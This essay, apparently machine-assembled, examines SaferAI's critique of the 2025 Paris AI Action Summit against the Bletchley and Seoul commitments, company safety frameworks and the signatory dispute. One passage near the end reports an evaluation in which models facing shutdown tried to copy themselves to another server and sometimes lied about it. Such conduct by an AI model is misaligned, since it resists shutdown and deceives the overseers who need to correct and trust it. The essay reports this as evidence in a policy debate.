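# SaferAI's criticism of the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

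## What had the earlier summits promised, and who is SaferAI?

SaferAI is a French nonprofit that works on risk management for advanced AI. After the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, its founder, Siméon Campos, and its head of policy, Chloé Touzet, criticised the meeting in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They called the summit "a setback for global AI risk management" and complained that France had turned away from work on severe AI risks begun at two earlier summits, at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul.

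How fair the criticism is depends a good deal on what governments and companies promised at the two earlier summits. Some of their promises were quite precise, but others barely committed them to anything.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed there on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration mainly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

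The signatories named two ways AI could cause serious damage. One is misuse, where somebody uses a model to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a pathogen. They called the other "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This is usually called loss of control, where a model acts in ways its makers did not want and cannot easily stop. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

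Their commitments to act on it were much weaker. Their agenda had two items: a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies across our countries". The word "respective" left each government to make its own policy, and the signatories added that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and law. They encouraged developers to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities. They set no thresholds or deadlines, though they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. The declaration opens with the benefits of AI and also covers bias, privacy, the digital divide and the UN's development goals.

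Bletchley's most concrete product was a plan for an independent scientific report, set out in a separate statement by the summit's chair, *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (2023). The countries present had agreed to support the report, and Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio is a computer scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, the field's highest prize. He and his colleagues were to summarise existing research without adding any of their own, make no policy recommendations, and publish before the next summit. A panel of government representatives would advise them.

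The scientists published an interim version of their report before the Seoul summit and the full version, the International AI Safety Report, about a week before Paris. (Campos and Touzet date the scientists' undertaking to Seoul, but it goes back to Bletchley.) Britain also announced an AI Safety Institute, a state body for studying and testing advanced models, at the first summit. *From Safety To Action* (2025), by the policy analyst Hugo Neuillé, recounts how Japan, South Korea and Canada launched their own institutes around the time of the Seoul summit.

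### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Companies made one set of promises on the first day, and government ministers made another on the second. The two sets are easy to confuse because both involve "thresholds" and mention the coming summit in France.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models. A risk threshold is a level of risk, or of model capability used as a proxy for it, above which a developer must add safeguards or stop.

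Suppose a company worries that its next model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. In its framework, it promises to run a trial before release in which people with no laboratory training attempt a key step of the work, half with the model and half with only a search engine. The company also sets a threshold in advance, meaning the result it would consider too dangerous, such as a clear majority of the first group succeeding where the second group fails. If the trial reaches that threshold, the company must add safeguards, such as filters on biological questions and better protection against theft of the model, and then test again. If the safeguards do not work, it does not release the model. Much of the value comes from setting the threshold before the company knows the result and before it faces pressure to meet a launch date.

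*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), by researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, similarly describes the frameworks as processes for deciding when a system has reached a high-risk capability threshold and for triggering assessments and safeguards once it has. Actual frameworks vary a lot. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most of the others, while Nvidia and Cohere emphasize domain-specific risks and do not focus solely on catastrophe.

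Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, also called the Seoul commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. According to AGORA's copy of the commitments (2024), the signatories promised to show how they had met these "voluntary commitments" by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks". The deadline was "the upcoming AI Summit in France".

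The companies also agreed on what their frameworks should contain. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain how it had arrived at them, with examples. It would also describe its safeguards and what it would do if a model reached a threshold. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk below the threshold.

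That commitment is strongly worded, but it left the companies a lot of discretion. They would choose their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that could include their home governments "as appropriate". A threshold could rest on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it was possible to tell whether a model had crossed it. Companies could change their approach later if they gave public reasons, and could withhold commercially sensitive details if the harm from publishing them would outweigh the benefit to society. They had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in checking all this.

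The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). France signed it. China took part in the talks but did not sign. The ministers were more specific than the Bletchley signatories about what could go wrong. They agreed that severe risks could come from a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or from one able or inclined to escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by "autonomous replication and adaptation" (copying and altering itself without permission).

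They then wrote that they planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds at which risks from frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. They aimed to develop proposals for consideration before the summit in France.

This is much softer than the British government's press notice that day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), which announced that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers had only agreed to plan some joint work and said they hoped for proposals. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, did clearly explain how the two promises differed. Companies were to set thresholds beyond which "they won't release their models", and countries would work together on "thresholds where risks become severe".

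Neither promise was legally binding. The companies called theirs voluntary, the ministers spoke of plans and ambitions, and nobody at Seoul gave any institution the power to check compliance or punish failure. The companies' promise was still easier to judge, because anyone could check whether a company had published a framework by February 2025. The governments made theirs collectively and named no one responsible for it, so if no proposals appeared, 27 countries and the EU would share the blame, with France perhaps bearing slightly more as host.

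In the Seoul texts, the companies used the Paris summit as a deadline but did not agree to present their frameworks there. Neither they nor the ministers asked France to set aside time for reviewing the frameworks. One can argue that the deadline made a follow-up session the obvious thing for the host to arrange, but France would not have violated the wording of the texts by leaving it out.

### SaferAI

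Campos founded SaferAI in 2023, the year of the Bletchley summit. He had previously co-founded EffiSciences, which runs training in responsible AI. SaferAI's approach is to apply risk management practices from other high-risk industries to AI developers.

SaferAI has four lines of work, according to the notice for a 2026 event, *Inside SaferAI*, from BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety. First, it researches risk models, which use an AI system's capabilities to estimate real-world harm from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or loss of control. Second, it advises leading AI companies on putting their safety frameworks into practice and publishes ratings of how well companies manage risk. Third, it works on technical standards. AI Standards Hub's profile of James Gealy, who leads this work at SaferAI, lists him as co-leader of a European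 standard on AI risk management and editor of an international specification on benchmarking large language models and red-teaming them (attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses). Fourth, it gives policy advice aimed at the EU, the OECD, the G7 and what BlueDot calls "middle powers".

The Seoul commitments matter to SaferAI because it grades the frameworks that came out of them. In one such exercise, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), all at SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Few organisations had read these documents as closely or had as much reason to mind if a summit ignored them.

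Campos was running SaferAI at the time of the Paris summit. A conference biography from two months later, SCAI's *Siméon Campos* (2025), lists him as founder and chief executive. Touzet's OECD.AI profile, *Chloé Touzet*, describes her job as persuading policymakers in France, Europe and elsewhere to promote sound risk management for general-purpose AI. She holds an Oxford doctorate in social policy and previously researched employment and social policy at the OECD. So the commentary came from the two people who spoke for SaferAI on policy, although RUSI published it as their personal view. The leadership has since changed: BlueDot's notice names Henry Papadatos, who had worked on the technical side of the company ratings, as executive director, and the OECD.AI profile *Siméon Campos* now lists Campos as founder and board member.

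SaferAI's funding is only partly public. On Manifund, a website through which donors support charitable projects, the grantmaker Adam Gleave reported that SaferAI could not publish a full list of its funders but had several institutional and private funders "from the wider AI safety space". Gleave was giving it most of the roughly $125,000 he had left to allocate. He thought it had quickly become a reputable and well-informed source on AI risk management, but he worried that its inexperienced leaders had taken on too many kinds of project at once.

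SaferAI's backers come from the field that most wanted the summits to stay focused on safety. Campos and Touzet were therefore never neutral observers of the change in agenda, though this is not evidence that they misread the Paris summit. Their factual claims need checking against the record like anyone else's.

### A third summit under a new name

That change had begun before Paris. The Bletchley meeting was called the "AI Safety Summit", but the second was called the "AI Seoul Summit", and the ministers there treated innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. Their statement of 22 May 2024 already used the name "AI Action Summit", nearly nine months before the event. Neuillé reports that the rebranding worried people in AI safety, who took it as a sign of a more growth-oriented agenda. They had some grounds for this, but every government that signed the Seoul statement had signed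 a text containing the new name.

France then widened participation much further than South Korea had, and brought in India as co-chair. The think tank CSIS reports in *France's AI Action Summit* that Britain had capped its summit at 100 people representing 30 countries, while France received more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries.

In *AI Action Summit* (2025), the French Foreign Ministry described the summit as building on advances made at Bletchley and Seoul. It listed three objectives: wide access to "independent, safe and reliable AI", AI that does less harm to the environment, and effective and inclusive global governance. The list does not include severe risks, safety frameworks or thresholds.

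The programme had five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global AI governance. Safety came under trust in AI. In *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*, the law firm Akin Gump says this theme aimed to consolidate the mechanisms for trust in AI, "based on an objective scientific consensus on safety and security issues". A few days before the summit opened, Neuillé described this theme as a continuation of the discussions at Bletchley and Seoul, though "no longer the central pillar of the event".

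## What did SaferAI object to, and does the record bear it out?

Neuillé saw safety losing its central place at the summit. Campos and Touzet were harsher, hinting that France had wanted this to happen. They wrote "Mission accomplished" just before calling the summit a setback.

RUSI dates their commentary only to 2025, but they probably wrote it between mid-February and July. They refer to the "UK AI Security Institute", a name Britain adopted a few days after the summit, as CSIS reports. They also call the drafts of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code for companies that make general-purpose AI models, promising, and the final version came out in July 2025. They signed the commentary in their own names, and SaferAI does not appear to have issued any other statement on the summit, so its criticism rests on this one short text.

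The complaints about the summit itself fill only three sentences. Campos and Touzet wrote that the summit sidelined the 100 scientists behind the International AI Safety Report and left out any follow-up from the companies that had promised safety frameworks. They also accused it of playing down the risks and abandoning the consensus-building of the earlier summits.

SaferAI thought the timing made all this worse. AI developers themselves were warning of misuse and accidents, and researchers were far from being able to control AI systems reliably. An investment race had also just begun. OpenAI had announced its $500 billion Stargate project, the Bank of China had proposed $137 billion for AI infrastructure, and France announced $112 billion of its own at the summit.

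### Where the scientists' report ended up

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had listed the report among the Paris summit's likely deliverables.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, said in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the report was discussed only in "a back room". *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, from the AI policy news site Transformer, includes the same detail and contrasts this side event with the company executives on the main stage. Wildeford likewise complained in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the report was made one of many side events and was otherwise ignored.

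All of these writers wanted the summit to concentrate on safety, and none of them identifies the room or the session. CSIS gives a similar but calmer account, which describes Bengio as "omnipresent at the side events" and says safety had almost vanished from the official documents. *AI evaluation and learning from high stakes industries and technologies*, a programme from the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, lists one of those events. Bengio had from 5.45 to 5.55 pm to present a 298-page report, and a former French prime minister had the ten minutes before him.

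The organisers promised in the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* that the week's discussions would start with science, and the week opened with an academic conference on 6 and 7 February. They also credited Bletchley with starting work towards "a solid scientific consensus on artificial intelligence", presumably a reference to the report. But the conference was about how AI is changing science and society, and it ended three days before the summit began. The summit's final declaration does not mention the report.

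"Sidelined" therefore seems accurate, because the scientists had many chances to speak in Paris, but apparently not where the summit's main business took place.

### The missing follow-up from companies

The official programme seems at first to contradict Campos and Touzet on the companies. The French government wrote in its press kit that the summit would be "an opportunity to take stock of existing voluntary safety and security commitments" by major AI developers, which is a fair description of a follow-up to the Seoul summit.

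However, the timetable in the same press kit has no slot for it. The organisers planned to spend 10 February on talks and round tables "focused largely on solutions offered by artificial intelligence". On 11 February they scheduled the leaders' plenary, a business day at the start-up campus Station F, and an exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and cybersecurity experts would work through simulated crises. The timetable is only an outline, so a missing session proves little by itself. Stronger evidence comes from CSIS, which reports that none of the companies presented its framework at the event and that they used the stage to show off new products.

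The follow-up took place elsewhere. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, participating organisations "hastily organised" presentations on company frameworks and emerging security threats in hotels around Paris. At least one gathering was less improvised. The OECD had announced AI Safety Connect, an invitation-only event on 9 February with a panel on safety at the leading AI companies. But a closed panel the day before the summit was a poor substitute for a public session, because outsiders could not hear the companies explain what they had done.

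Campos and Touzet were right that the follow-up was missing from the main programme. Their word "excluded" may go too far, since it suggests that somebody proposed a session and France turned it down, which nobody reports. They could have strengthened their case by mentioning that the French government had announced a review that the Seoul texts did not require.

Nobody seriously disputes that people discussed safety in Paris. Campos and Touzet themselves praised the side events for showing a year's progress in risk management research. In Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), Rebecca Finlay, head of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, was confident that important discussions were taking place, even if the official actions brought no tangible progress.

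### Science fiction and "exaggerated anxieties"

Campos and Touzet describe banners in the main hall of the Grand Palais that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, used similar language. According to Xinhua's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025), she told the opening ceremony that it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world". In the press kit, she had written of demystifying AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality".

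Neither remark mentions catastrophic risk, and on their own they could just mean that the summit would show people useful applications. But Ó hÉigeartaigh had good grounds for taking the opening address as a dismissal of existential risk. Transformer's *Leaked* had reported before the summit that Bouverot called catastrophic risks "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them.

The phrase "exaggerated anxieties" is weaker evidence. Campos and Touzet put it in quotation marks but do not say who used it, and it appears in neither the press kit nor the final declaration. It might be their translation of a French remark or their own summary of the organisers' attitude. Until somebody finds a source, it should not count as a quotation from the organisers.

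The organisers called safety and security "central to trust" and promised work on cybersecurity and the serious risks of malicious use. The Paris Peace Forum's *The Forum's Program* lists sessions on cybersecurity, disinformation and children's development that the forum helped run as part of the summit. But the organisers dropped loss of control, a risk that the Bletchley signatories had named alongside misuse and that SaferAI and its allies found especially worrying. The press kit's section on trusted AI does not mention it.

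### What the Paris statement left out

Campos and Touzet say almost nothing about the summit's declaration, except that Britain refused to sign it. The omission is strange, because the declaration is probably the best evidence for their case.

The French president's office released the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (the Paris statement) on 11 February 2025. Only one short paragraph deals with the Bletchley and Seoul summits. In it, the signatories commend the two summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They then promise to keep addressing the risks to "information integrity" and working on transparency.

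The Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready before Paris. The Paris signatories offered none, and they did not say that the work was late, would continue, or would pass to another body. Their statement does not contain the words "threshold", "frontier" or "severe", and it contains "risks" only once, in the phrase about information integrity.

Even the sentence about voluntary commitments is weaker than it seems, because in diplomatic language to "note" something is to acknowledge that it exists without endorsing it. "Voluntary commitments" also most naturally means the companies' promises, in which case the governments did not mention their own promise. They closed by listing upcoming meetings at which they would follow up on their commitments, including a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO ethics forum in Thailand, but did not assign work on thresholds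 to any of these meetings.

In the statement, the signatories also reaffirmed their support for a UN dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use. Nine countries founded a platform for public interest AI. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* describes the text as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, though it is hard to see what it adds to them on severe risks.

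France also had advance warning. Transformer published a full draft, dated 30 January, in the week before the summit. Its article quoted the Seoul promise on thresholds and pointed out that the draft did not mention it. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk".

The organisers then changed almost nothing. "XX countries" became "over 100 countries", and the passage on Bletchley and Seoul stayed the same word for word. The Council of the European Union (2025) circulated a copy on 7 February with one real difference: the signatories say they have "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In both the leaked draft and the final text, they only take note of discussions in other forums. Negotiators may have tried the sentence and dropped it, or the Council may have had a different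 draft. Either way, the omission of thresholds was no longer an oversight by the time leaders met.

### Who signed, and why Britain and the United States did not

The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada has 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Élysée's list from 11 February also seems to have 58 countries, but it includes Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia. It adds several organisations, including the UN, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face.

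The list of signatories complicates the charge that France gave up on consensus. Far more countries signed in Paris than at Bletchley or Seoul, including China, which had not joined the Seoul ministers' statement. But the Paris text avoided the subject of the earlier agreements, and six of the 28 Bletchley countries did not sign it. Wildeford lists them as Britain, the United States, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines. The first two host most of the leading AI companies.

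A British government spokesperson said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Keir Starmer's spokesperson told Reuters that Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest.

Campos and Touzet suggest that Britain's refusal can be read as a willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy. This reading has some support, since the Bletchley signatories had worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are national security problems. But Campos and Touzet paraphrase Britain as citing "national safety concerns". Britain had said "security", and the change makes its objection sound closer to SaferAI's than it was. Within days, Britain also removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute.

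Britain may also have refused to sign because the United States did. Herbie Bradley, formerly of that institute, told Transformer before the summit that if the Americans declined to sign, Britain should strongly consider doing the same. This does not show that ministers reasoned that way, but it makes the refusal weak evidence of British loyalty to Bletchley.

The United States gave no immediate reason. CSIS reports that the US disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* says the American delegation objected to mentions of existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the UN. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times for much the same list.

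The reported American objection about existential risk is puzzling, because neither the leaked draft nor the final text mentions such risk. If the reports are accurate, the Americans may have objected before 30 January, or they may have been warning France not to add anything. Either way, the United States would be partly responsible for the gap that bothered SaferAI. A stronger passage on severe risks might have pleased the British, but it would hardly have won over a US administration whose vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had not come to talk about AI safety.

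### Did the companies keep their promise?

Campos and Touzet complain that the companies' follow-up was missing from the programme, but they do not say how many companies had anything to present. Most of them did, though some only just.

The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, graded the sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which it publicised on 19 February. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had failed to fulfil every part of the promise. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic received the best grade, a B-minus.

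The ten companies counted as failing include some that published incomplete frameworks. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, breaks the tracker's results down into six companies that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly met them and six that had fallen short, so ten of the sixteen had done at least part of what they promised.

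The list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives the same number. It includes twelve companies with published frameworks, but two of them, Magic and Nvidia, signed up only after Seoul. The other ten were among the original sixteen: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR has updated the list since the summit, so it can't be used to confirm exactly who met the deadline, but it closely matches the tracker.

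Wildeford says Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, four of the ten, published new frameworks in the run-up to the summit. He takes this as a sign that summits can push companies to act. This seems right, because a company that publishes just before a deadline is usually responding to it.

The companies' published frameworks were often vague or incomplete. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was "commercially practicable". The Seoul commitments called for conditions for halting development, but METR still found none in the frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI when it compared them in December 2025.

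The companies therefore partly kept their promise to publish, and the deadline probably helped, but the public review failed completely. In an open session, governments could have asked Meta what "commercially practicable" meant, or asked the companies without frameworks when they would publish them. One of those companies was Mistral AI, which Wildeford calls France's "national champion", so the session would have been awkward for France as host. No evidence shows that this is why France did not hold one. Without a session, the job of questioning the companies fell to a small watchdog with no power over them, and Wildeford had the impression that nobody cared that Mistral's framework was missing.

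## Who agreed with SaferAI, and who defended the summit?

Many people criticized the summit, but hardly anyone criticized Mistral. Many called the summit a "missed opportunity", though they disagreed about what France had missed. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, used the phrase in a company statement because he wanted more attention to AI's risks and to keeping democracies ahead. MacCarthy (2025) used it in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* because Britain and the United States had not signed the summit's declaration, which he liked.

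### Researchers and campaigners who feared catastrophe

Andrea Miotti of ControlAI told Transformer that the leaked draft of the declaration was "a wasted opportunity" to build on Bletchley and Seoul, and complained that it contained nothing about the security risks of superintelligent AI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, called the draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer. Governments could still have fixed the draft, but they changed almost nothing, so the criticism also applies to the final text.

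Russell was just as critical at the next summit, in New Delhi. He said that governments were letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" and called this "a total dereliction of duty" (Fortune, 2026).

After the summit, Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the declaration's "appeasing words that lack substance" a step backwards for international collaboration, Davies reports in *'Devoid of any meaning'*. His institute had urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS. Tegmark also said the text's weakness had led countries to refuse to sign. This may be true of Britain, but the American objections had little to do with weakness on security.

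Yoshua Bengio also waited until the end of the summit to comment. Although he had chaired the report that the organisers sidelined, his statement was the mildest of the four. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces it in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. Bengio praised the discussions on health and the environment, then wrote that leaders needed to take AI's major risks "much more seriously" and that the summit had missed its chance to make them do so.

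All four agreed with SaferAI that France had neglected severe risks. In their RUSI commentary, Campos and Touzet write about misuse, accidents and unreliable control, but never mention extinction, existential risk or superintelligence. They mainly wanted procedural steps from Paris: a proper hearing for the scientists and a follow-up with the companies. Someone who finds human extinction far-fetched could accept nearly all of that, but would have trouble with Miotti's claim that company bosses were rushing to build something they admitted could "end all life on Earth".

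Wildeford made almost the same procedural complaints as SaferAI but disagreed about investment. Campos and Touzet thought the new investment race would probably make AI more dangerous. Wildeford thought French investment was good, partly because he preferred data centres in France to ones in China or the United Arab Emirates, and partly because Europeans might regulate more sensibly if they built more of the technology themselves.

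Amodei is SaferAI's most awkward ally, since his own company, Anthropic, was competing in the AI race. He cited Bengio's report on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and he wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and help outside evaluators measure dangerous capabilities. Campos and Touzet had not asked for enforcement in their commentary, so he went further than they did on this point. Enforcement would have burdened Anthropic less than its rivals, since it already had the best grade in the Midas Project's tracker. But Amodei's first priority was for democracies to lead in AI, with more attention to who controls chips and the equipment for making them. SaferAI did not argue that any side should win.

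### Critics who had other harms in mind

David Leslie, who directs research on ethics and responsible innovation at the Alan Turing Institute, told Davies that the declaration did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms". He meant harms that researchers could already see as companies scaled up their systems. He also wanted more discussion of inequality between countries, including their access to computing power and the terms on which smaller countries trade with large tech companies.

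Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, the think tank whose programme had given Bengio a ten-minute slot, was more bothered by the wording. She said that "sustainable" and "inclusive" meant nothing unless the signatories agreed on definitions, which she doubted. She thought they had "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights. She partly blamed the number of countries involved, since a text that everyone can accept tends to end up as platitudes. That is a problem for SaferAI too, because Campos and Touzet wanted both consensus and firm action on risk. Galissaire did like the planned observatory on AI's energy use.

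In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated systems, attacked the idea that Europe needed bigger models, more infrastructure and lighter rules. They refused to join France's new Coalition for Sustainable AI because its founding document contained no enforceable obligations, and called such documents "window-dressing". They welcomed Current AI, the public interest foundation launched at the summit.

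Like SaferAI, Müller and Spielkamp disliked the investment race. Their complaint about non-binding promises also applies to the Seoul commitments, which they did not mention. They differed from SaferAI on what a good outcome would be. SaferAI advises the companies that build large general-purpose models on how to manage the risks. Müller and Spielkamp doubted that such models were the right thing to build at all, given the water and energy they use, the working conditions of the people who help train them and the power they give to a few firms. AlgorithmWatch would still have had most of the same objections if every company had presented an excellent safety framework in Paris, a result that would have delighted SaferAI.

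### The case for a wider agenda

In an interview shortly before the summit, Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy, said she wanted to broaden the conversation beyond Bletchley's to include effects of AI that people could already observe, such as those on jobs and the environment. She also wanted to build public databases. She gave the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, which depended on one that biologists had filled over decades. A new foundation would pay for more such databases, including some for languages that current models handle badly. Governments would provide half the money, and industry and philanthropists a quarter each.

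Some researchers had wanted such a change since Bletchley. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who attended the first summit, called its focus on existential risk "really problematic". Margaret Mitchell, an ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that worries about existential risk had crowded out many others and often gave policymakers nothing specific to do. This is a serious argument, because in early 2025 a government could fund a database or measure a data centre's electricity use, but nobody could tell it exactly how to keep a future superhuman system under control.

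Bouverot thought companies had already made "quite a lot of commitments", so France would try to make them fit together instead of collecting new ones. That was reasonable too, but it makes the lack of a session on safety frameworks harder to excuse. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, warned before the summit that commitments without follow-up "might just be empty words".

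She was more careful about loss of control than her critics suggested. When discussing AI systems breaking free of their operators, she said, "There's no evidence of that risk today". She said separately that there had been "a bit of a science fiction moment" around the time of Bletchley. Transformer reported that she had dismissed catastrophic risks as science fiction. If it was relying on this interview, it combined the two remarks and made them broader. She did not deny that AI could help somebody make a weapon.

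Even the narrower claim was doubtful. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had put leading models in a fictional scenario where they faced being shut down. Some, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, tried to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes lied about it when questioned. Bouverot could fairly have said that no AI system had come close to escaping, because the attempts failed and the server was part of a test, but it is much harder to say that they were no evidence of a risk.

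Bouverot and Bengio disagreed about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. She wanted to work from "the level of scientific consensus, whatever level of consensus is reached". He accepted that experts differed widely on how likely loss of control was, but thought the possible harm was bad enough to justify precautions before they agreed. One can agree with Bouverot on this and still think she ran the summit badly. By her own standard, the International AI Safety Report belonged on the main stage, because it was the best available account of where scientists agreed and disagreed. By September 2026, Bengio was urging the UN Security Council to support licences for frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

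MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, was blunter than Bouverot. He argued that politicians had been embarrassed to endorse fears of human extinction but afraid to dismiss them, so they had adopted "AI safety" as a vague term for both those fears and ordinary security problems. He saw Paris as a chance to drop the talk of extinction for good. He still wanted governments to test advanced models for bias and for their ability to help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or spread disinformation. He praised the British and American institutes for examining o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

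MacCarthy and SaferAI therefore disagree less than his title suggests. Weapons and cyberattacks are two of the main harms SaferAI studies, and he would drop only loss of control. But the Paris summit wasn't the kind his argument supports, because its statement contains nothing about biological weapons, cyberattacks or testing models. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the British institute, had pointed out to Transformer that the draft contained nothing concrete on government testing. Britain then refused to sign, partly because the text had little on national security, which covers most of the risks MacCarthy calls "real", although he still wanted Britain to sign.

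The most enthusiastic defence is an unsigned article from eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, which calls the summit "a triumph of clarity and purpose". On this view, a fairly small group of countries and companies at Bletchley defined the problem around speculative dangers, while the Paris summit included far more countries and turned to jobs, consumer protection, monopolies and help for developing countries, with a stronger role for the UN. People who will live with AI but have no part in building it surely deserve a say in which problems come first. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* likewise found a consensus that the summit had made more room for competing visions of AI. Even Wildeford thought that Current AI, which started with $400 million, was "clearly a good thing".

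The eTrade for all article and the RUSI commentary hardly differ on the facts. The article says the statement's wording comes close to ignoring the companies' safety commitments, and treats this as progress.

Many of the people who work on inequality, labour and corporate power were also unhappy with the summit, which weakens this defence. Leslie, Galissaire and AlgorithmWatch all thought it had done too little about their own subjects. At the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the tech industry, Kak and Myers West supported France's public interest project but expected it to fail unless governments also confronted a market "rigged in favour of a few tech giants". On employment, the signatories offered little more than a network of observatories. France had widened the agenda, but the summit didn't produce strong action on either present or future risks.

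The summit could also have addressed both. Bengio had said beforehand that he completely embraced the aim of spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries. With around 100 side events over ten days, the organisers could have given company frameworks an hour on the main stage without cancelling anything on jobs.

### France or the United States?

Campos and Touzet blamed France and mentioned neither JD Vance nor the American refusal to sign, a large omission given what Vance said on 11 February. According to Mowshowitz, Vance told the leaders that he was there "to talk about AI opportunity", and that the AI future would "not be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. His best argument was that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the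 incumbent.

Fei-Fei Li, a machine learning pioneer who gave the summit's keynote address, praised Vance's speech as unusually forceful on the opportunities of AI, according to The Times' *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*. Wildeford agreed with Vance that Europe regulated technology too heavily, but he and Mowshowitz both rejected Vance's argument about incumbents, because the largest tech companies had mostly lobbied against AI safety rules.

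The Americans may also have influenced the declaration. According to the Times report that Ó hÉigeartaigh cited for RUSI, the United States had stipulated that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. Mowshowitz concluded that the French did not deserve all the blame.

Other accounts are closer to the one from CSIS. The Times' own report after the summit and an official quoted in the Financial Times' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* both point to wording on international cooperation, not existential risk.

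The leaked draft, dated 30 January, already omitted existential risk, so American pressure after that date cannot have removed the subject. The draft mentioned the UN and the environment, and so does the Prime Minister of Canada's copy of the final text. If the Americans demanded that all three subjects be left out, France had already omitted existential risk and kept the other two.

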